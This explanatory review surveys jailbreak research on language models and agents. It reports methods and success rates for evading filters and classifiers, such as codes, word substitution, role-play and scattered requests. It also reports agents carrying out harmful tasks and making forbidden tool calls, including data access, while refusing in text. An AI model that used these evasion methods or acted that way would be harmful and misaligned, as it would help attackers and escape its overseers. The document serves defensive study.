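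Both attacks also need access to the target model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI do not share. An attacker can instead prepare prompts on a model whose files are public and then try them on a closed one. If the prompts still work, the attack transfers. Transfer also weakens monitoring, because the attacker can do most of the trial and error on his own computer, where no provider can see or ban him.

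AutoDAN's prompts transferred much better than GCG's. Those that Liu and colleagues made for Llama 2 worked on GPT-3.5 for 66% of requests, compared with 17% for GCG's. The handwritten DAN prompt had worked for under 1%, so evolving a prompt that GPT-3.5 nearly always refused was often enough to get past its refusals. But prompts made for Vicuna worked on Llama 2 only 6% of the time, and the success rate on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was below 1%.

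Zhu and colleagues got further with GPT-4. They used Microsoft's Azure service, which checks both the prompt and the answer for harmful content, and they counted how many attacks survived each stage:

| Attack and target | Passed the input filter | Also got past the model | Also passed the output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN on GPT-3.5 | 79% | 66% | 59% |
| GCG on GPT-3.5 | 90% | 17% | 13% |
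| AutoDAN on GPT-4 | 79% | 29% | 29% |
| GCG on GPT-4 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The input filter stopped twice as many readable prompts as gibberish ones, possibly because a harmful request is easier to recognise when the text around it makes sense. GPT-4's protection came mostly from its own refusals, and the output filter added very little.

Several things could explain the difference between 29% and less than 1% on GPT-4. The two teams used different services, requests and scoring methods. Liu and colleagues' prompts also descended from DAN, which OpenAI had been working against for months, whereas Zhu and colleagues' did not. All these models date from 2023, so neither figure shows how a current model would respond.

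### Looking for a change inside the prompt

A finer measurement might catch fluent attacks that an average misses. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested this on 1,012 prompts from five automated attacks, including both AutoDANs. They paired these with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexities of the more fluent attacks.

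On this test, a plain perplexity filter did no better than chance. Given a random attack and a random harmless prompt, it ranked the attack as more suspicious 46% to 51% of the time, depending on the model. The matching guarantees a result like this, but the harmless prompts were questions from existing collections, many in languages other than English, so a real service would receive similar ones.

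Their own detector follows the model's uncertainty about the next token through the prompt. It takes the operator's system prompt as the normal level, then keeps a running total of how far each token of the user's message lies above or below that level. The total never falls below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

Here Zₜ is the deviation at token t. If the deviations are +1, −2, +1 and −1, the running total is 1, 0, 1, 0. If they are +1 four times in a row, it is 1, 2, 3, 4. An alarm set at 3 sounds only in the second case, so it responds to a lasting change rather than one odd word. Such a change often occurs where the user's request ends and the machine-generated text begins.

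The detector ranked the attack as more suspicious in 82% to 91% of pairs. The best windowed perplexity filter for each model did so in 77% to 91%, and was slightly better than the new detector on Vicuna-7B. The running total worked even better when Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied it to ordinary perplexity scores on Llama 2, which suggests that adding up small deviations matters more than the choice of signal.

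The detector is not accurate enough to block prompts by itself. With the threshold Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose for Llama 2-7B, about one alarm in five was false, even though half the prompts were attacks. In real traffic, where attacks are much rarer, most alarms would probably be false. They propose using the detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a slower safety classifier made by Meta. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4% of them attacks, this avoided 17% to 22% of the calls to Llama Guard without reducing accuracy.

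It also covers only machine-made text added at the end of a request. The paper leaves for future work both attacks at the start of a prompt and instructions hidden in material that an agent's tools return. It predicts that an attacker could search for text that keeps the model's uncertainty steady, much as AutoDAN searched for text with low perplexity.

### Attacks that vary more

Newer automated attacks depend less on old prompts. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) works out its own persuasion strategies and stores them for reuse. In *AutoDAN-Reasoning*, Liu and Xiao (2025) made it try more candidates for each request, which raised its best success rate to 84.5% on Llama 3.1-70B but only 33.7% on OpenAI's o4-mini. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) found in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering,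 can talk other models into harmful answers when given only written instructions to do so.

The 97% success rate in that last experiment combines the results of 36 pairings of attacker and target: 68 of the 70 harmful requests got the worst possible score in at least one pairing. At least one attacker succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of the requests, but against Claude 4 Sonnet on only 3%.

None of these attacks produces text that a perplexity filter would flag as unnatural. But a defender can look for resemblance to known attacks instead, which works well against the original AutoDAN. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, tested 17 attacks on up to nine models with eight defences. The defences included a perplexity filter, three versions of Llama Guard, and Prompt-Guard, a small classifier that Meta trained to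 recognise jailbreak text. The table shows average success rates for some of the attacks.

| Attack | No added defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (handwritten) | 62% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 63% | 57% | 36% |

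Liu and colleagues' version of AutoDAN has the same weakness as the handwritten prompts it starts from. Chu and colleagues explain that attacks built from a fixed set of seed prompts produce texts that resemble each other and differ from what ordinary users write. Prompt-Guard could therefore recognise the whole family, including unseen variants. This is a clear improvement on blocking exact wordings, which a few typing errors defeated in Shen and colleagues' tests.

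PAIR and TAP, by contrast, have a language model write a new prompt for each request and revise it after a refusal. DrAttack disguises the request behind harmless-looking wording. These three attacks leave no common template to recognise, and they and COLD kept success rates above 15% with every defence switched on. Chu and colleagues did not include AutoDAN-Turbo or attacks by reasoning models. Since these also write varied text without fixed seeds, they probably have more in common with PAIR and TAP than with the original AutoDAN.

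Some of the remaining successes may not be failures of the defences. The questions are the same 160 that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised because many were not harmful, and the nine models already answered 42% of them on average without any jailbreak. If a rewritten question was harmless and looked like ordinary text, a filter should have let it through. The zeros for AutoDAN are easier to interpret, because Prompt-Guard reacts to the jailbreak text whatever the question is.

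Running all eight defences together could also block more harmless requests than running one alone. Seven of them are filters, and the eighth only adds a reminder to the prompt. If each filter wrongly blocked, say, 2% of harmless requests, the seven together would block between 2% and 14%, depending on how much their errors overlapped. The comparison also didn't test attacks adapted to the defences, so Prompt-Guard's perfect score against AutoDAN applies only to AutoDAN as published. Trained detectors have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

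## Models that refuse in chat and comply as agents

The attacks and filters of 2023 dealt with models that only wrote text. From 2024, researchers put similar requests to agents and found that a model may refuse a request in chat but carry it out, often without a jailbreak prompt, once it has a browser or other tools.

### The same request in chat and in a browser

In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2024 on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks they wrote. Each model received the tasks once as a chatbot and once as a browser agent. In 47 tasks, the agent has to produce harmful content and deliver it, for instance as an email or a social media post. The other 53 require harmful actions, such as repeatedly trying to log in to someone else's account.

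The chat and browser versions of each request differ slightly. For example, one chat version asks for an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, and the browser version also gives an address to send it to. The researchers built 40 imitation websites for 77 of the tasks so the agents could not harm anyone. The other 23 tasks needed outside websites, and the researchers watched those runs so they could step in.

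For most tasks, GPT-4o judged the agent's behaviour from either the text it had typed or the list of actions it had taken. Ten tasks used a simple counter instead, which classed more than three login attempts, for example, as harmful. GPT-4o judged only whether the agent had tried to do the task, so a clumsy attempt counted as much as a successful one. Kumar and colleagues found both false positives and false negatives in GPT-4o's judgements, but thought them too few to change the main result.

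GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests as a chatbot and 74% when asked directly as a browser agent. The researchers then tried four attacks on the requests that each agent had refused: a fixed opening text that they compare to DAN, two machine-generated strings, and rewording by hand. At least one method worked for every request to the GPT-4o agent.

| Model behind the agent | Asked directly | With the DAN-like text | Reworded by hand | At least one method |
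|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 25% | 48% | 65% | 74% |
| o1-mini | 24% | 25% | 84% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 37% | 70% | 75% |
| o1-preview | 13% | 18% | 63% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 11% | 40% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 12% | 73% | 75% |

The attack columns include requests that the agent had already carried out when asked directly, and in the last column the attacker had up to five tries. When asked directly, GPT-4o complied with 74% of requests, the highest rate of any agent, and half of the agents complied with 22% or less. The DAN-like text raised compliance only slightly among the more resistant models, whereas people who reworded each request succeeded far more often.

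Neither the added detail in the browser version nor the mere presence of tools seems to explain the gap for these models, which leaves the rest of the agent's set-up as a possible cause. Because agents depend heavily on tool calls, Kumar and colleagues also gave the models the browser version with dummy tools but without the rest of the agent software. The models refused about as often as in chat.

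*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a web agent with its underlying model. According to Shahriar and colleagues, the model refused all the malicious tasks when used alone, but the agent did not refuse 46.6% of them.

### Whether the agent can finish the job

An agent that agrees to a harmful task may still fail at it. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how much of the task each agent completes. It contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, with four variants of each task. Each task requires two to eight tools, which are simulated and have no effect outside the test.

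Each task has its own checklist. For a fraud task, it might cover whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right person. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. The harm score is the average mark, with partial credit, so 50% does not mean that the agent completed half of the tasks.

| Model | Harm score, asked directly | Refusals | Harm score, with jailbreak | Refusals | Score on harmless versions |
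|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 22.0% | 68.8% | 2.3% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.4% | 56.1% | 3.5% | 64.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 83.7% | 6.6% | 90.5% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% | 91.2% | 4.3% | 92.0% | 38.6% |

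Mistral Large 2 scored 82.2% on the harmful tasks without any jailbreak, slightly more than on the harmless versions. The study's chat comparison did not include Mistral, so this result alone does not show a gap between chat and agent use. The model may have refused very little in either setting.

The jailbreak in the table was one fixed template, originally written for chatbots and slightly adapted. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from refusing most tasks to carrying out most of them. On the tasks it did not refuse, the model scored 81.9%, almost the same as on harmless tasks, so the jailbreak had not made it less capable. The template failed on Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. Llama's scores were also low partly because it had difficulty writing valid tool calls.

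To compare chat and agent behaviour directly, the researchers rewrote some of the tasks so that a text answer was enough. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these chat requests and 50.0% of the agent tasks. Three Claude models had refusal rates about seven percentage points higher in chat than as agents. These gaps are much smaller than the one BrowserART found for GPT-4o. With the jailbreak added, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% of requests in chat but only 29.5% of tasks as an agent, while Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent.

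Adding a short instruction to the system prompt to refuse malicious or illegal requests cut GPT-4o's harm score under the jailbreak from 72.7% to 9.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.7% to 29.4%, but hardly changed Mistral's. Andriushchenko and colleagues had not adapted their jailbreak template to this instruction, and they note that further work might produce a more effective template.

Coding agents allow a stricter test because researchers can run the programs the agents write. *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with requests for malicious software, with and without an agent around them. With the agent, the average attack success rate rose from 31% to 45%, or about 1.4-fold. The mean of the seven models' individual increases was 1.6-fold.

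Six of the seven models became easier to misuse as agents, but GPT-4.1's figure fell from 34% to 15%. It still agreed to help in about 35% of cases as an agent, but it often asked a clarifying question, and the automated test had nobody to answer it. An ordinary attacker would have answered, so the lower figure is weak evidence of the model's safety.

This comparison used only bluntly worded requests. When Saha and colleagues requested the same kinds of program without the telltale terms, the GPT-4.1 agent's rate rose to 49%. Across all seven models and both wordings, 58% of requests produced harmful code, but only 27% produced harmful code that ran without errors.

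### Why refusals might not carry over

Kumar and colleagues suspected that developers had trained the models to refuse mainly in short conversations, with few examples of browser tasks. Experiments by Gupta, Saha and colleagues in *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026) support part of this explanation. The team gave five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, matched requests in chat and with tools available. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to a forbidden tool call when tools were available. The team used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls and a language model to judge which chat answers were refusals.

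Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, published a month earlier, changed the set-up in steps. They gave AgentHarm's requests to eight open-weight models:

- A system prompt that encouraged tool use, without any tools, had little consistent effect.
- Showing the model the relevant tools, while asking for a conversational reply, lowered refusals by 9 to 55 percentage points.
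- Telling the model to use the tools brought the total drop to between 16 and 84 points. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 94% of requests to refusing 10%.

Some of the drop may come from a change of measure, because a language model judged the chat answers, while the researchers judged the tool conditions by looking for particular tool calls. The researchers also found that the models' internal activity still contained information about how harmful a request was when the models had tools, but the models refused only at a higher level of apparent harm than in chat. Failure to recognise the harm therefore probably does not explain most of the drop.

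These experiments show that refusal in chat does not reliably carry over to tool calls. They do not show that the choice of training examples is the cause, because none involved retraining a model with more agent refusals and measuring the difference. Gupta and colleagues tested one internal cause and found that, in four of the five models, a signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

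The results also conflict with BrowserART, where tools alone made little difference. Kumar and colleagues tested large models, mostly commercial ones, and inferred that their developers had already trained them to refuse when given tools. They also gave the models dummy tools, while Rodríguez and colleagues supplied the ones each task needed. Either difference could have affected the results. In another experiment, from *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026), a jailbreak's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 58% to 20% when it arrived as the result of a simulated tool call. The tool in that experiment delivered the request instead of carrying it out, and GPT-4o may treat such text with more caution than a message from its user.

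A second explanation is that each step of an agent's harmful task looks innocent. In a login attempt, for example, each click is ordinary and only the sequence does harm. This cannot explain much of the result in BrowserART or AgentHarm, because most of those requests state their purpose openly at the start. It fits better where the purpose is hidden. In Saha and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 produced harmful code for 32% of requests in an empty workspace, but for 88% when it had to complete a malicious file and 91% when the file was replaced by a larger malicious project. The tasks differed between settings, so the surrounding code may not explain the whole increase.

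*SEAM* (November 2026) tests this more directly with computer tasks whose harm becomes apparent only when the agent combines information from several screens. Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action, while on medical tasks several other models did so in 20% to 95% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took the harmful action in 3.6% of cases at low reasoning effort and 0.2% at high effort, but at high effort it ran out of steps in 95% of the risky runs. *SEAM* concludes in its title that agents know the harm and commit it anyway, which again suggests that recognition is not the main problem.

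A third, unconfirmed explanation is the length of the text an agent has to read. Kumar and colleagues put about 25,000 tokens from a Wikipedia page before each chat request. Compliance rose only for Gemini 1.5, so length alone was not enough for the other models. An agent's context also contains its own earlier actions and the state of the task, which may influence it more than an unrelated article, but the experiment did not test this.

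Another cause may be that agent software keeps running after a refusal. In chat, the model usually does nothing more after refusing until the user writes again. In BrowserART's logs, some agents refused up to five times in a row and then took an action. Saha and colleagues saw the software respond to a refusal with a standard message to continue. The model then began to plan and recast the harmful program as an educational example.

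These extra chances to comply could produce a large gap. If GPT-4o had an independent 12% chance of complying at each of the ten steps BrowserART allowed, it would comply at least once 72% of the time. This is close to the observed 74%, but that may be coincidence, since the steps are not independent and some requests are much easier than others. In the logs, agents do reverse their refusals, but neither study measured how much of the gap this causes. Developers could test this by having the software end the task at the first refusal, which might also be an easy defence to add.

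### Tests on models of 2026

Such a rule would fail if the model used the tool before or while refusing. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, February 2026) tested six models for this behaviour, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models worked as assistants in six fields, such as finance and education, with tools that gave access to sensitive data. Most requests used jailbreak techniques, including role-play.

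When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final text 266 times, but in 211 of those runs (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden tool call. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. The models may have made some of these calls to explore before deciding to refuse, but by then they would already have opened the records. A test that checked only the final answer would have counted all of these runs as safe.

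The operator's system prompt made a large difference. The table shows the share of runs without any forbidden call.

| Model | Prompt encourages tool use | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 80% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 31% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24% | 33% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50% | 21% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25% | 30% | 64% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15% | 23% | 60% |

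Claude leads mostly because it avoids tools. With the neutral prompt, it used none in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. The benchmark is strict, because in most fields it forbids any call to a tool that holds sensitive data. Even so, only 3.8% of runs with legitimate requests broke its rules.

In one run, Claude was given a role-play prompt much like DAN. In its written reasoning, it identified the jailbreak and rejected the character. It then requested four passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the system's access controls would decide whether the user was entitled to them. The software blocked the requests, but they would have succeeded in a version of the test without such controls. By a rough keyword count, Claude recognised the risk and acted anyway in 87% of its failures. A model taught to reject the character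 in a DAN-style prompt may therefore still carry out the task.

Refusals were also rare in a test of hacking tasks. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (June 2026) reports that six of eight models refused at most 5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash never refused, while GPT-5.2 refused most often. The study did not include the same requests in chat, so it cannot show whether access to tools lowered the refusal rate.

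Some developers now test agent behaviour separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes two methods. In one, testers place the model partway through a prepared task where the next step would be unsafe, and see whether it refuses. In the other, a second model tests it interactively. The report gives low rates of harmful compliance but leaves out offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because they were hard to simulate realistically. The prepared tasks make models easy to compare, since every model faces the same decision, but they cannot show how often a model would reach that point on its own.

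### The red-teaming competition of 2025

Most of these studies used a fixed set of requests. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute let the public attack agents and adapt their attacks to the agents' responses. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models in 44 scenarios and got the agents to break their rules more than 60,000 times, about 3% of attempts.

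The paper calls all of these attacks "prompt injection", but many were jailbreaks in the sense used here. In one scenario, a patient tries to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. In another, the user tries to talk a customer-facing sales agent into charging ten times the legal price for insulin. The paper calls attacks by the user "direct" and attacks through instructions hidden in material the agent reads "indirect".

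Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, indirect attacks in 27.1%, and all attacks combined in 12.7%. If the combined figure is a plain average across sessions, about a third of the sessions used indirect attacks and produced about 70% of the successes. The competition's headline results therefore mostly concern prompt injection. The 5.7% is the better guide to jailbreaks, although a session could include several attempts and many participants were skilled and competing for prize money.

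The difference was greatest for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase. Direct attacks, in which the user openly asked for the action, succeeded in 4.2% of sessions. Indirect attacks, which hid the instructions in a document, succeeded in 36.8%. The comparison is only approximate because the two kinds of attack were not tested in the same scenarios.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks as a benchmark and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. A single attack broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attempts, nearly every agent had broken its rules in most scenarios. At the competition's 3% success rate, ten independent attempts would have succeeded in only about 26% of scenarios. The benchmark's success rate is higher because it contains only attacks that had already worked on some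 model. Someone with a collection of proven attacks could therefore expect to succeed more often than a newcomer trying ten ideas of their own.

Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the others too. Some were templates that could be reused by changing only the request, and one of these made Gemini 1.5 Flash break the rules in 58% of the scenarios. Common methods included text that imitated the operator's instructions or the model's own reasoning. Claude models were the most resistant in the competition, but participants eventually succeeded against every model for every type of target behaviour. More capable models were not reliably safer, and extra reasoning time brought little or no consistent benefit.

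### Limiting what an agent can do

If a model cannot be relied on to refuse, its developers can limit the consequences of a wrong decision. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents a well-known example, CaMeL, which keeps the choice of actions separate from the material the agent reads.

Suppose a user asks an office agent to send reminders for last month's unpaid invoices. From this request, one model writes a short program to find the unpaid invoices, look up each customer's address, draft the reminders and send them. The documents the agent reads cannot add steps to this program, so if a customer has written an email telling the agent to forward the whole customer list, the program has no step that would do it.

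Planted text could still corrupt a value that the program uses, such as an address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its origin, a protection that does not depend on a model recognising the attack. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the software checks these labels before each tool call and applies rules based on them. It could, for example, refuse to send a confidential file to an address that came from an incoming email.

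The price is that the agent completes fewer tasks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives the original result on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary office tasks with prompt injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests found a much higher cost:

- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), from February, reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks (37.5%) with its rules switched on.
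- *SecureClaw* (2026), from June, reports 29 of 97 harmless tasks (30%), while none of 629 attacks succeeded.

Both papers present rival systems, and CaMeL's software had to be adapted for the second paper's test, so their figures may be biased against CaMeL. But they show how much a defence's rules affect which tasks an agent can complete. Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is difficult to allow if text in files must never direct the agent.

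Planning in advance is also harder when the agent operates a whole computer, because the contents of the next screen are unknown. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (January 2026) adapted the method to this setting. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and about 40 points where the program had to branch, compared with four.

None of this stops a malicious user. CaMeL takes its plan from the user's request, so if he asks the office agent to bill customers for goods they never ordered, the program will bill them. The instruction came from the user and the addresses came from the company's own list, so the checks on origin pass. Within CaMeL, the only remaining safeguard is that the model writing the program may refuse, so the defence again depends on refusal training.

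Limits that the operator sets for every user work against jailbreaks. In the competition's medical scenario, the rule against opening other patients' records was an instruction in the system prompt, and the lookup tool accepted any patient's number. A tool that returned only the current patient's record would have prevented that breach whatever the model did. Such limits would not stop the false invoices, because they use permitted tools and addresses.

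Limits of this kind can be tested without a working jailbreak. *Bounded Agents* (August 2026) describes a test that inserts the malicious tool call directly, as if an attack had already succeeded. The method suits both jailbreaks and prompt injections because the source of the attack doesn't affect the test. In a separate test on ordinary tasks, the limits reduced the completion rate by 8.6 percentage points.

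Cartagena and Teixeira tested software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. With hostile users and neutral system prompts, it lowered the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, but some leaks remained in every case. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the software as without it, so the software reduced leaks without making the models more cautious.

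## Classifiers around a deployed model

Limits on tools do not help when the answer itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a chemical weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's defence for such cases, which adds two trained classifiers to the model's own refusals. The defence covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and mainly targets universal jailbreaks, of which the paper gives DAN as an example. Someone without scientific training would need reliable, detailed answers to a long series of questions to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on one question is much less useful to them than one that works on nearly all of them.

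### How the classifiers work

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language for what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, the rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the list of permitted subjects, the classifiers block too many harmless questions.

Language models then turn the rules into training examples. A model without refusal training writes questions on every subject in the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic adds a large set of ordinary questions from contractors as further examples of what to let through. If a new danger or type of attack appears, the company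 can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

The input classifier is a language model that blocks harmful requests. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the main model, since the output classifier might not recognise a harmful answer written in that code. A DAN-style prompt should affect the input classifier less than the main model, because the classifier's only task is to judge the text.

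After each token the main model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software ends the reply. Checking token by token also lets users start reading before the answer is complete.

To train this classifier, Sharma and colleagues had it predict the label of a whole answer from each of its beginnings. At first it was scored on each estimate separately. Later in training, the score shifted to the highest estimate so far:

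score at token t = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

Each score is the highest estimate so far, so estimates of 2%, 10%, 60% and 30% give scores of 2%, 10%, 60% and 60%. With a threshold of 50%, the reply ends at the third token, and the lower fourth estimate has no effect. Using the maximum therefore matches a live product, where a stopped reply does not resume.

### How the first version performed

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part over two months. Participants knew how the system worked and could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

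None of the 113 submitted reports had successful answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine reports had more than six successful answers. When the answers had to be as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report had more than five. A software error made one report appear to contain a universal jailbreak by letting through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

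Participants tried DAN-style templates among many other methods. Those with the best reports mostly took advantage of the grading rather than using established universal jailbreaks. Some reworded a question until it looked harmless, while others got very long answers that scored well because of their length. Sharma and colleagues therefore believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

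Willison was disappointed that the target was a single universal jailbreak, since a technique that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The paper argues that a complex process has many steps and an attacker needs help with most of them. If an attacker needs every step and gets a usable answer 60% of the time, his chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, but his chance of getting through three is 22%. The paper's argument works for long scientific projects, but Willison's objection is stronger for harms that need only one or two good answers.

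The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for use in a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more selective version that covered only chemical weapons. They extended the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers.

Anthropic tested its classifiers with automatically generated jailbreaks, including techniques left out of the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, according to the company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The initial rate was high partly because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training.

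In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of this system with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours making more than 300,000 attempts. Nobody got past the system on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total. Successful methods included codes, harmless substitutes for suspicious words, and role-play.

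Two features of the challenge made it easier than attacking a real product. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions in the answer. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers after a successful attack. But a determined attacker of a real product would have more than a week.

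Neither test involved an agent. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a chatbot with preset questions, which leaves open how well the classifiers work in other settings.

### Why a classifier can't simply be stricter

The prototype's 44% refusal rate is an extreme case of a problem that affects any filter for rare events, which is that false alarms can outnumber correct detections. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones would block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 54 blocked requests would be harmful.

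In general, the share of blocked requests that are harmful is

b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. When b is as low as 0.01%, even a small f produces far more false alarms than correct ones. The table shows what happens to the same million requests with three invented settings.

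| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 99% | 2% | 99 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

Moving from the second setting to the third blocks four more harmful requests and 15,000 more harmless ones. This could be worthwhile if each of the four might contribute to a mass killing, but it is hardly worthwhile if they are requests for insulting poems. Customers who get too many false refusals may also switch to a less protected product.

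False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because one task can involve many checks. If a task needs 100 checks and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of harmless tasks will set off at least one. At 0.05% per check, the figure is about 5%.

False refusals also accumulate as a company adds classifiers for more subjects. If twenty classifiers each wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless requests, and their errors were independent, together they would block about 9.5% of harmless traffic. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, notes that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to guard without blocking useful work. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent, for example, but security staff ask every day how break-ins work. This helps explain why companies reserve their strictest classifiers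 for a few subjects and leave most other harms to refusal training and lighter checks.

The problem is less severe when a provider looks at accounts instead of single requests. Participants in the public challenge averaged about 900 attempts each. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a harmless user who sends 100 requests would set off 0.5 false alarms on average, while someone developing a jailbreak might set off dozens of alarms. Repeated alarms are therefore better evidence for a ban than a single one, but they are not proof, because some harmless users, such as chemists, tend to set off false alarms repeatedly.

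### What the successor changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that later tests revealed in the first design. Attackers could hide a forbidden request from the input classifier by scattering it through harmless-looking text and having the model reassemble it. They could also get the model to answer in disguised language. The output classifier received only the answer, so it could not always identify what the words stood for.

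The first change was to replace the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. For example, a riddle about cooking may seem harmless on its own, but the prompt can reveal a harmful meaning by explaining what each ingredient stands for. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two it replaced, because it used a larger model to check the answers.

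To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues used a lightweight classifier to select which exchanges a more accurate one should check, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues proposed for Llama Guard. The lightweight classifier's false alarms do not directly lead to refusals, so it can be far more sensitive than one that blocks exchanges by itself.

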